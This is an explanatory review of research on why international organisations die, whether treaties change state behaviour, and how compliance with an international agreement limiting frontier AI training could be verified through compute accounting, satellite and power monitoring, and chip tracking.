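She suggests that having members in many regions protects an organisation, because a crisis in one region leaves the others still wanting its services. The Union of Banana Exporting Countries, which lasted from 1974 to 1996, had no members in other regions to rely on. Her headline figure for this effect is that European organisations were seven times as likely to die as global ones. That figure needs care because the model holds constant whether membership is open to all states, and regional organisations almost by definition restrict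 it. In the same model, restricted membership goes with a lower risk of death, which offsets much of the regional disadvantage. The gap in plain death rates is far smaller, at 28% for global organisations and 41% for regional ones.

Survival also varied with an organisation's subject. In any given year, technical and scientific organisations were about 40% less likely to end than economic ones. Many of the oldest survivors, such as the International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union, set standards that every country needs and few governments fight over. Security organisations were the most likely to end without a successor.

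The risk of death fell with age and levelled off at around 50 years. This may be because organisations become safer as officials gain experience and governments adapt to their rules. But the average risk would also fall if no organisation ever changed and some were weaker than others from the start, because the weak ones would tend to die first. For example, if 50 weak organisations each had a 5% yearly risk of death and 50 strong ones each had a 0.5% risk, the average would start at 2.75%. After 50 years, about four weak and 39 strong organisations would remain, and the average risk would be about 0.9%.

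### Wars, depressions and four case studies

The 2018 article was exploratory. In *What kills international organisations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) set out hypotheses about why organisations die, compared turbulent periods with calm ones and added four case studies. With slightly revised data, she counted 216 deaths. The table gives her figures for death rates for most of the years since 1914, first per decade and then for each period as a whole.

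| Period | Worldwide or regional upheaval | All organisations | Under ten years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–23 | First World War and its aftermath | 35% | 35% |
| 1929–38 | Great Depression | 22% | 26% |
| 1939–49 | Second World War and its aftermath | 27% | 55% |
| 1950–55 | None | 19% | 11% |
| 1956–67 | Decolonisation, mainly in Africa | 19% | 16% |
| 1968–78 | None | 8% | 15% |
| 1979–88 | None | 6% | 5% |
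| 1989–98 | End of the Cold War | 18% | 10% |

The link between upheaval and the death of organisations is fairly clear, except in the early 1950s. Her further claim, that upheaval is especially dangerous for young organisations, rests heavily on evidence from the Second World War. After the Cold War, young organisations died less often than older ones.

She had also expected organisations with broad tasks, or with central powers to monitor members and settle disputes, to cope better. Neither feature clearly helped in the two periods she examined closely, 1939–49 and 1968–78.

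The case studies suggest that having its own income can help an organisation survive, a factor her statistics did not measure. Governments set up the Bank for International Settlements in 1930 to handle German reparations, and the reparations ended two years later. In 1944 the conference that founded the International Monetary Fund called for the bank's liquidation because of its wartime dealings with Germany. It survived because European central bankers valued it and it earned its own income. The International Bureau of Education, a small body in Geneva, issued postage stamps during the war to pay for sending books to prisoners.

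Whether the education bureau survived depends on the definition of death. The case study presents it as a typical survivor because it came through the war, while the 2018 article gives its absorption into UNESCO in 1969 as an example of how organisations die. Either description is defensible, because the bureau kept much of its independence inside UNESCO.

### The study that found staff mattered most

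Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, sampled 150 organisations from a list of 534. By 2014, 36 of the 150 had died, 16 had been replaced by a new organisation and 9 had been integrated into an existing one. The remaining 89 were still running.

They report that the size of the secretariat was the only significant predictor of death. In their model for the years since 1945, the hazard for organisations with more than 50 staff is roughly a ninth of that for smaller ones. This estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error compatible with anything from about a fiftieth to three-fifths. In the version that goes back to 1815, the hazard for the larger organisations is about a quarter of that for smaller ones.

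"Only" is slightly too strong. In some versions of the model, organisations that decide by majority vote start out at greater risk than those that need consensus, and become safer after about ten years. Organisations with a single task also seem to become more vulnerable over time.

In the study, clauses that let members amend a treaty or leave it made no difference to whether an organisation survived, which surprised the researchers. Lawyers negotiate hard over these clauses, and people who expect AI to change quickly tend to want them. But about three-quarters of the organisations had them, so there were few treaties without them for comparison.

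Only four organisations with large staffs in the sample ceased to exist. Three ended when the political order around them collapsed: the League of Nations, the commission that supervised the occupied Rhineland after the First World War, and the Soviet bloc's economic council. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, was closer to AI because it promoted international cooperation on computing. Debre and Dijkstra attribute its end to a rapidly changing field and competition from UNESCO.

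### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they count deaths differently. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) does not count replacements as deaths, and it reports an overall death rate of 26%, well below Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 39%. It also reports that only 10% of major organisations had died, against 33% of minor ones. It classed an organisation as major if it had many members, strong institutions or a large staff.

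But the definition of death does not explain why membership matters in only one of the studies. When Eilstrup-Sangiovanni ran her model again without counting replacements and mergers, large membership still went with a lower risk of death. Staff size does not seem to be hiding the effect either, since Debre and Dijkstra found no significant link between membership and death even when they left staff out of their model.

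The timing of the membership count is a more likely reason. Debre and Dijkstra recorded membership year by year, which removes the advantage that long-lived organisations get when researchers count only at the end. Their sample also had only 36 deaths, and a study that small can easily miss a moderate effect, so finding no effect of membership is weak evidence that there is none.

They also found that wars between members and falling national incomes did not significantly predict an organisation's death. This conflicts less with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's results than it seems to, because she compared periods of upheaval with calm ones, while they tested whether organisations died more often when their own members fought each other or grew poorer. Most of their models also begin in 1945, after the worst years for international organisations.

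### Do officials keep organisations alive?

Officials have reasons to fight for their employer and some means of doing so. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for other governments to pay more and kept operating. A large secretariat can also help members reach compromises or find the organisation a new purpose. *The Survival of International Organizations* (2025), a book by Hylke Dijkstra and colleagues, examines this idea through detailed case studies of how organisations responded to threats to their existence. These studies can show that officials made a difference in a particular crisis, but not how often officials do so.

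A simpler possible explanation for the correlation between staff size and survival is that governments hire many officials for the organisations they value and keep those organisations going for the same reason. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this possibility and do not claim to settle the question.

Their data have other problems. They took staff numbers from an organisation's last year on record, when a failing organisation may already have lost staff. They had exact numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. If they found no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy in the literature on an organisation, they classed it as small, which made obscure dead organisations more likely to end up in the small group. They also made sure the sample included six prominent living organisations, among them the UN, the European Union and NATO, which biases the comparison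 a little further towards their result.

They checked older yearbooks and found that most large organisations had been large from the start. Only two showed a fall in staff. This is decent evidence against the idea that organisations simply accumulate staff by surviving, but governments may still invest more from the start in bodies they intend to keep. A convincing test would need organisations that received larger staffs for reasons unrelated to how much governments wanted them.

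### Empty shells and afterlives

An organisation can also count as surviving while doing almost nothing. To be counted in Debre and Dijkstra's data, it needs only a secretariat, three members and a full meeting once every ten years. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) examined how active international economic organisations were. According to Dijkstra and Debre's summary, she found that half were functioning and the other half were either dead or "zombies", which continue to operate without progress towards their goals. She linked activity to the quality of an organisation's staff and their freedom to act.

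Some zombie organisations become active again. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take over its presidency, and resumed meeting in 2012.

In other cases the organisation dies but its work continues. Of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 218 dead organisations, 61 had a successor and 40 merged with another body or were absorbed by one. In *Governance Abhors a Vacuum* (2024), Dijkstra and two colleagues followed 26 major organisations past their dissolution and found that parts of them commonly survived elsewhere. The number of deaths therefore overstates how often cooperation ends, although cooperation also fails in some organisations that survive.

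### When members leave

States leave international organisations less often than the news suggests. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945 and found little sign that nationalism was the main cause. States were more likely to leave when their aims had moved away from those of other members. One departure could also encourage others, which is part of the danger when a leading state leaves.

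An organisation's survival after a member leaves depends a good deal on who remains and what they can do without that member. In November 1936 Germany withdrew from the commissions that managed shipping on the Rhine, Danube, Elbe and Oder. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that the Rhine commission still operates, while the others never met again. The Rhine stayed under Western control after the war. On the Danube, the Soviet Union controlled most of the votes and refused to restore the old arrangement.

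A group of smaller states can also end an organisation by leaving together. A body that fought locust plagues in southern Africa closed in 1970 after newly independent African members, at odds with South Africa and Portugal, left to form their own organisation. UNESCO, by contrast, survived the loss of its American funding in 2011.

Small organisations can lose the fewest members before they count as dead. The datasets require at least three member states, so an organisation with three counts as dead when one leaves.

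### A small, new AI body

An organisation founded by five governments to test frontier AI models would be new, have few members and probably start with a small staff. In both studies, such organisations die more often than average. Under Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model, it would face nearly twice the hazard of dying of a similar body with 25 members, although that figure depends on her end-of-life membership counts.

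An international AI organisation's subject could help or hurt its chances of survival. If it wrote testing standards that companies everywhere used, it would resemble the old technical organisations with the best survival record. If it inspected rivals' data centres, it would look more like a security organisation. Even as a technical body, it would work in a field that changes quickly, and such change helped to end the informatics bureau.

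These studies are weak grounds for a forecast. In the periods in the table, between 5% and 55% of young organisations died, depending mostly on world events, and the founders of an AI body don't know what events it will face. The studies also give little reason to think that copying the survivors would improve its chances. Recruiting a hundred members might help it last longer, but it could also make agreement harder among the few governments whose companies build frontier models, and earlier research on cooperation generally favoured small groups.

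The datasets would exclude many possible AI institutions. The International Committee of the Red Cross is missing because states are not its members, so its 163 years of survival are not evidence for or against these findings. A body founded by AI companies or private citizens would be missing for the same reason, and an agreement between the United States and China alone would have too few parties to be included. The datasets also leave out bodies created by existing organisations, which would exclude the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI. An earlier study by Cheryl Shanks and colleagues included such bodies, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reports that they died at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992 than organisations founded directly by states.

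## Whether international agreements change what states do

To find out whether agreements that survive also change behaviour, some researchers use game theory to work out when self-interested states would keep a promise that nobody can enforce. Others compare states that joined an agreement with states that did not. These comparisons are difficult because governments choose which agreements to join.

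### When a promise enforces itself

Much of the theory starts from a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states have agreed not to build a certain weapon, and in each round each state either complies or cheats. If both comply, each gets a payoff R. If both cheat, each gets a lower payoff, P. If only one cheats, it gets the highest payoff, T, and the other gets the lowest. Each state therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both cheat and get P, although both would have preferred R.

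States that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to keep their agreements, because a state that cheats today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described two tournaments in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another over many rounds. One of the simplest programs won both times. It cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's previous move. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony*, published the same year, that international institutions support such cooperation by giving governments information about one another's conduct and making it easier to negotiate. The institutions don't need the power to punish, because their members can do that themselves. Morrow (2009) takes the same view of international law in *The Laws of War as an International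 Institution*, and thinks it works only as far as the parties can enforce it among themselves.

A state's discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the future matters to it. With d = 0.9, a payoff in the next round is worth 90% of the same payoff now. A government that expects to lose office soon, or doubts that the agreement will last, has a low d.

Suppose each state complies until it catches the other cheating, and then cheats forever. Permanent compliance is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A state that cheats and is caught by the next round gets T once and P ever after, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

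d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, d must be at least 2/4, or 0.5.

If cheating stays hidden for k rounds, the cheat collects T in all of them before the punishment starts. The condition becomes

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

| Rounds of cheating before discovery (k) | Lowest d that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

A state with d = 0.8 would thus keep an agreement if the other side could detect a violation within three rounds, but would break it if detection took four, so better inspection can make up for a lack of patience.

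The calculation also assumes that the victim can hurt the cheat after discovering the cheating. Suppose instead that one round of cheating wins a lead worth L in every later round, whatever the victim does. As long as L is below R, the condition for complying is d ≥ (T − R)/(T − L). With L = 2.5, d must be at least 0.8. With L = 3, the same as R, d would have to be 1, meaning that the state did not discount the future at all. With L = 4, the cheat gets 5 and then 4 forever, while a state that complies gets 3 forever. No value of d is enough, because the payoff from cheating is higher in every round. A government that expected a secret lead in AI to be permanent would be in this position, even if it cared a great deal about the future.

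The model shows when cooperation is possible but does not predict that it will happen. Two states that always cheat are also in a stable pattern, because neither gains by stopping first. Permanent punishment is a bad rule when governments can misread each other, since a single false alarm would end the agreement. Nobody can measure T, R and P for a real government. The model is more useful for identifying what makes cheating attractive than for calculating whether a particular treaty will hold.

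### Why good compliance can mean little

Governments keep most of their agreements. By the early 1990s a group of scholars who became known as the managerial school, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, had concluded that governments do so with hardly any threat of punishment. They argued that governments usually break a rule because it is vague, because they lack the means to comply, or because economic and social conditions have changed. They recommended helping the state comply, settling the dispute and making everyone's conduct more visible. They considered retaliation clumsier, since breaking a rule of a large treaty in response to one member's violation also hurts the members that complied.

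In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states rarely violate treaties, but argued that this does not show states will obey demanding rules without enforcement. They imagined a school-board member who counts wrong notes at concerts to find out whether cutting orchestra rehearsals has done any harm. She may hear no more wrong notes than in a district that made no cuts, but only because her orchestras switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, so a low rate of violations could mean only that they avoid making demanding rules.

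Downs and his co-authors define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrated its importance with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and have a discount factor of 0.95. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, the threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to deter cheating. With deeper cuts, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%. That figure depends on payoffs chosen for illustration, but the general pattern that deeper cuts require longer punishment does not depend on those exact numbers.

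The arms treaties of the Cold War fit the argument fairly well. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze each side's land-based missile launchers at the number it already had or was building. The second would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70%. The START agreement went much further, cutting the strategic missiles and bombers it covered by about 30% and warheads by 40%. But the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time, so nobody can say how many weapons the country would have kept without a treaty.

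In trade, enforcement grew stronger as the rules grew more demanding. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, either party to a dispute could block a ruling. After the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995, a ruling stood unless every member rejected it. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper commitments without stronger enforcement. The system later weakened because the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and from December 2019 the WTO had too few to hear appeals.

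One instructive case is that of oil tankers, which used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for balance and then pump the oily water back into the sea. An international agreement limited these discharges from 1954, but tankers kept discharging three to thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks, and shipowners complied almost perfectly, even though the tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo. An inspector in port could see whether a ship had the tanks, whereas catching a discharge on the open ocean was nearly impossible. Port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about 20,000 dollars a day, far more than the usual fines.

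Ronald Mitchell, who did the original research on tankers, belonged to the managerial school and stressed that violations had become much more visible. His critics considered the threat of detention the important change. The new rules introduced both changes at once, so it is impossible to separate their effects in this case. In the model's terms, the rules reduced k and increased the penalty for being caught.

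Downs and his co-authors picked their examples to refute a sweeping claim, so the examples cannot show how often governments cheat on purpose. Some governments do, and Japan and Italy both built cruisers about a fifth larger than they had announced under the 1922 Washington naval treaty, which is hard to blame on vague wording. By contrast, Russia's late phase-out of CFCs, with a new timetable and foreign money, went much as the managerial school would have advised. The critics also concede that new technology, price changes, changes of government and new ideas have together done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement. But they deny that anyone can use a good record on easy treaties to predict compliance with hard ones.

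### Do treaties constrain governments or sort them?

Even a demanding treaty can appear to change behaviour when it does not. In a hypothetical world of a hundred governments, fifty dislike currency restrictions and impose them in 10% of years, while the other fifty impose them in 60% of years. A treaty against the restrictions changes nobody's behaviour, but forty of the first group sign it and only ten of the second. Signatories then have restrictions in 20% of years and non-signatories in 50%. A researcher who compared the two would credit the treaty with a large effect, although the difference comes entirely from which governments signed.

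Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its founding agreement, which commits them not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade without the Fund's approval. Political scientists have argued over whether accepting it changes what governments do. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she accounted for economic conditions.

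Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that governments may differ in ways that no dataset records, such as how committed their officials are to open markets. She modelled the decision to sign and later behaviour together to estimate how much the same unrecorded factors influenced both. She found that those factors mattered a good deal and that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

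Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed with von Stein that selection was a problem but disputed her answer. A treaty can attract governments that already mean to comply and also make it harder for them or their successors to change course, so evidence of selection does not rule out an effect. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors were distributed. They instead matched governments that had signed with similar ones that had not, and still found that the commitment reduced restrictions.

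Matching can only pair governments on characteristics that someone has measured, and von Stein was concerned about the unmeasured ones. Her method deals with hidden factors only if its assumptions about them are right. Neither side could settle the matter with the same records. Simmons acknowledged in a later review of the field that almost every study of treaties faces this difficulty and that the available remedies are highly imperfect. The effect of Article VIII is probably smaller than the first study suggested, but not necessarily zero.

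### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to measure the effects of treaties. Using the methods that medical researchers use to combine clinical trials, the team searched eleven databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had tried to measure the impact of a treaty among more than two countries. Only 82 of these studies reported their results in enough detail to combine statistically, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with the co-author Mathieu Poirier. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

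Trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended results, with or without formal enforcement. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no significant effect on average. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, which allows a court, committee or other authority to impose a definite penalty such as a fine or expulsion. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

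*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, an article on drug-resistant infections, helps to explain that exception. Trade agreements exchange benefits, so a country that loses sales because another breaks the rules has a reason to object and can withdraw benefits in return. Human rights treaties offer no such exchange. If one government tortures its prisoners, other governments lose little and would gain nothing by torturing their own in response.

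The study's evidence does not fully support its title. To combine results as different as child deaths and trade volumes, the researchers converted each one into a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its margin of statistical uncertainty. This measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is, so the same effect gives a Z-statistic about twice as high in a sample four times as big. A field can also show no significant effect because few researchers have studied it well. Poirier and Hoffman write in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that many treaties outside trade and finance have either failed or not received enough rigorous study to show a benefit.

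The most alarming result is that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with lower human rights ratings and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties to win diplomatic approval, knowing that they will rarely face consequences for breaking them. But this result also needs care. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, so researchers have almost no countries outside it to compare and must rely largely on when each country joined. Ratings can also worsen because monitors become stricter. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time* (2014) that monitors had become stricter, and countries that ratified the UN's torture convention looked better after he corrected for this than they had before the correction.

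The researchers found larger effects when studies measured them from the date of signing. Hoffman, writing for Democracy Without Borders, reports much smaller effects at ratification and none when treaties entered into force. He and Poirier think that the attention and contacts surrounding a negotiation may matter more than the legal obligation. Selection could also explain this pattern. A government may sign a treaty just after it has changed its policy for other reasons, and the change will then look like an effect of signing.

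*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2019) compared cigarette consumption after the treaty's adoption in 2003 with forecasts based on earlier trends. Worldwide consumption was already falling, and it did not fall significantly faster after adoption. Adults in rich countries smoked on average over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while those in poorer countries smoked over 500 more. Tobacco companies may have shifted their marketing to places with weaker rules. The result depends on the forecasts, though, and people in poorer countries might have smoked more anyway as incomes rose.

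### The laws of war

Two statistical studies of the laws of war, published a year apart, seem to contradict each other. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) examined every war between states from 1900 to 2003. They tested whether states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on conduct in war, deliberately killed fewer enemy civilians. They found no evidence of this, even among democracies or in wars where both sides had signed. States did kill more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and wars to conquer territory, because they expected the killing to help them win.

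Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Adam Chilton's review of Morrow's later book explains that the data run from the Boxer Rebellion in 1899 to the Gulf War in 1991 and treat each pair of enemies separately. In the Second World War, for example, Japan and the United States form one pair and Germany and the United States another. Morrow rated how well each side obeyed the law in nine areas, including the treatment of prisoners and civilians. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each was more likely to obey it and to respond to the other's behaviour. Democracies that ratified a treaty complied better than those that did not, but ratification alone made no difference for other governments.

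The studies measured different things. Valentino and his co-authors counted civilians whom states killed on purpose. Most of Morrow's nine areas concern something else, and reciprocity has a better chance of working in several of them. If both sides hold prisoners, for example, each can retaliate at once against the other's men. Reciprocity is less likely to stop an army from bombing cities to force a surrender, because that army has already decided that the gain is worth the reprisals, and a weaker enemy may be unable to retaliate. For most of the period there was also little law on bombing civilians, so signatories had promised less than they had on prisoners.

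Morrow also found that compliance was worse where individual soldiers had more scope to break the rules. A government that decides not to use gas can be fairly sure that its army will obey, because soldiers can't use gas unless someone manufactures it and issues it to them, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner or a villager. The enemy then has to judge whether a killing was official policy or one man's crime, and may retaliate for something the government never ordered. In the later book *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow adds that violations tend to come early in a war. Perhaps some governments never intended to comply and show it at once.

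This explanation does not entirely remove the disagreement, because both studies tested whether it helps when both sides have signed, and they got different answers. Morrow's ratings also involve more judgement than a count of the dead, although counts of civilian deaths are often rough. Governments also chose whether to ratify, so the democracies that did may have been those that already meant to treat prisoners decently. Morrow describes their ratification as a signal of what they intend to do. The studies are compatible with the view that the laws of war restrain governments when the enemy can respond in kind, but do little when a government thinks that killing civilians will win the war.

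### Peacekeeping

Research on peacekeeping provides the strongest evidence that an international institution reduces violence. It has an advantage over research on treaties because the UN sends soldiers to some conflicts and not others, and troop numbers rise and fall during a mission.

The effect of UN peacekeeping is hard to measure because the UN does not choose its missions at random. Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) compared civil wars after the fighting had stopped and found that peacekeepers tended to go where peace was most fragile, so a plain comparison understated their effect. After she allowed for this, the risk of renewed war was less than half as high where peacekeepers were present. Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti (2008) matched similar conflicts with and without UN missions. They also found that missions made peace last longer after a war, but saw no sign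 that missions sent during a war ended it sooner.

Fortna's earlier research on about fifty ceasefires between states bears more directly on treaties. Peace lasted longer where the two sides had agreed on stronger terms, including demilitarised zones and joint commissions to deal with disputes. A demilitarised zone makes a surprise attack harder and a violation easier to see. A commission gives the two armies a way to sort out an accident before either retaliates.

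A second group of studies examines whether peacekeepers save civilians. Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon (2013) used monthly data on civil conflicts in sub-Saharan Africa from 1991 to 2008. Their model predicted about 106 civilian deaths in a month without UN troops and fewer than two with 8,000 troops. Unarmed observers brought no such benefit. However, *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians* notes that Matthew Kocher examined the same data and found little evidence of any effect. Hultman and her colleagues published a reply. Death counts are hard to analyse because a few catastrophes account for so many victims. In Rwanda, for example, the UN cut its force during the genocide, so very few troops coincided with an enormous number of deaths.

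Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek (2020) addressed the selection problem by using the rotation of African governments on the Security Council. The timing of the rotation has little to do with how any particular war is going, and a government with a seat can steer more peacekeepers towards conflicts it cares about. The researchers could therefore study changes in troop numbers that came from the rotation and not from the violence. More peacekeepers still meant better protection for civilians. The method works only if a Council seat affects the war through peacekeepers alone, but a government might also use its seat in other ways, such as pressing for sanctions or mediation.

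By 2020 the results were consistent enough that Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, proposed studying how, when and why peacekeeping works rather than whether it does. Ratner, summarising their review, writes that scholars agree on the drop in violence against civilians, although Kocher's analysis shows that not all of them do. In later research, Smidt argues that a mission's civilian staff, as well as its soldiers, protect people by reporting abuses and helping communities resist armed groups. Gizelis and Olsson (2024), in *What Has Peacekeeping Ever Done for Us?*, note that peacekeeping has increasingly fallen into disrepute, even though studies find that it limits violence and helps prevent wars from restarting.

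Håvard Hegre, Lisa Hultman and Håvard Nygård (2019) simulated the years 2001 to 2013 under different UN peacekeeping policies. They estimated that spending 200 billion dollars on missions with strong mandates would have reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds compared with a world without peacekeeping. The estimate assumes that larger missions would have worked as well as existing ones and that host governments would have let them in.

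Peacekeepers do several things that should help in the repeated game. They see violations quickly, they can tell each side that an incident was an accident, and armed troops make an attack more damaging to the attacker. But most of the evidence on peacekeeping comes from civil wars in poor countries, where the UN's soldiers can be stronger than at least some of the fighters. No one has put peacekeepers between two great powers, and any permanent member of the Security Council could veto an attempt.

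### Where theory and measurement agree

In both the model and the data, states are more likely to comply when cheating can be met with retaliation. Agreements have the best record where an injured party can withhold something the cheat wants, as in trade. They do worse where the victims are a government's own citizens or an enemy's civilians. This kind of retaliation does not need a court or inspectors, which may be why trade treaties worked even without formal enforcement.

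The model may also explain why transparency alone showed no effect in Hoffman and colleagues' review. Faster discovery of a violation deters a government only if it then faces consequences. Fred Iklé made this point about arms control in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" The tanker rules worked when inspectors could both see a violation and keep the ship in port. This does not prove that adding penalties would make a treaty effective, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Downs and colleagues would expect some governments to respond to penalties by weakening the rules or refusing to join.

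The evidence on how the number of parties matters is weaker. Poirier and Hoffman report that effects tended to shrink as more countries took part in a negotiation, perhaps because each one had to be accommodated. Downs and colleagues similarly suggest that a small group can set more demanding rules and enforce them, though this means leaving out states that would often have to break them. A treaty among the few governments whose companies build frontier AI could follow that advice, but it would conflict with other countries' wish to have a say in rules that affect them.

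If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of frontier models, either country could respond to cheating by resuming its own training, much as countries can retaliate under the trade treaties. Each would therefore need to discover a violation while it could still catch up. No statistical study has measured the effect of an agreement in which a few months of secret cheating might permanently decide the outcome. The closest examples are nuclear agreements, but the leading powers already had their weapons by the time inspectors arrived after 1945.

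## Whether compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of AI models, each would want to catch the other cheating early enough to respond. Some critics doubt that this is possible. Hatz lists Stewart among those who object to the nuclear comparison because AI is digital and hard to detect. A trained model is a file, so inspectors can't weigh it as they can plutonium. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and copying them leaves no mark on the original. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that a government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it.

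Most proposals would inspect compute, on the grounds that training a frontier model is much harder to hide than the finished model file. Training takes thousands of specialised chips, running for months in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment.

### A worked example

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that auditors could use to calculate how much compute a cloud company's customer has used. The formula multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the number of seconds they ran.

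Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, which is about ten times the compute used for the strongest models of 2024, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). A government wants to finish such a run secretly in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, using chips like Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, each chip would perform about 3.1×10²¹ operations in 90 days, so the run would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, it would draw roughly 45 megawatts (MW).

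The weakness of this approach is that training becomes more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows how much compute the same result would require later, with tenfold added as a middle case.

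| Yearly efficiency gain | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 10,700 chips, 15 MW | 3,600 chips, 5 MW |
| 10× | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 320 chips, 0.45 MW |
| 60× | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 540 chips, 0.75 MW | 9 chips, 0.01 MW |

A violator who took a year instead of 90 days could do the work with even fewer chips, about 900 at threefold gains. Newer chips also do more computation per watt.

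How much efficiency gains matter depends on the treaty's aim. They help everyone, so whoever has the most compute will probably still train the most capable models, and a treaty covering only those models could still rely on monitoring the largest sites. A treaty meant to stop anyone from building a model that reaches a fixed level of danger would have to lower its compute limit every year.

### Looking for hidden sites

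Satellites can distinguish a large data centre from other buildings mainly by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out what cooling sites of different sizes need. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and fits into some 2,000 square metres, but it needs a bank of cooling towers that would normally serve a much larger building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Satellites would probably find the 45 MW site in the example and miss the 5 MW one.

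The 10 MW threshold comes from a single project by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But governments can disguise sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that one could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records show a data centre as a large load that hardly changes between day and night. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, so the records alone cannot identify AI. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation to see the records, and a government could keep a site out of them by powering it off the public grid, perhaps with a reactor like those on naval ships.

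### Tracing the chips

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips more than searching for buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the high-speed memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre, and owners would report every later sale. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to keep working for new chips even as the treaty's limit falls, because inspectors would track each chip individually.

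A registry misses chips that were already in circulation when it began and any that are smuggled later. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips could simultaneously carry out about thirty runs of the original size in the example, or 280 of the smaller size two years later. Finding a chip's location is harder than finding its owner. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

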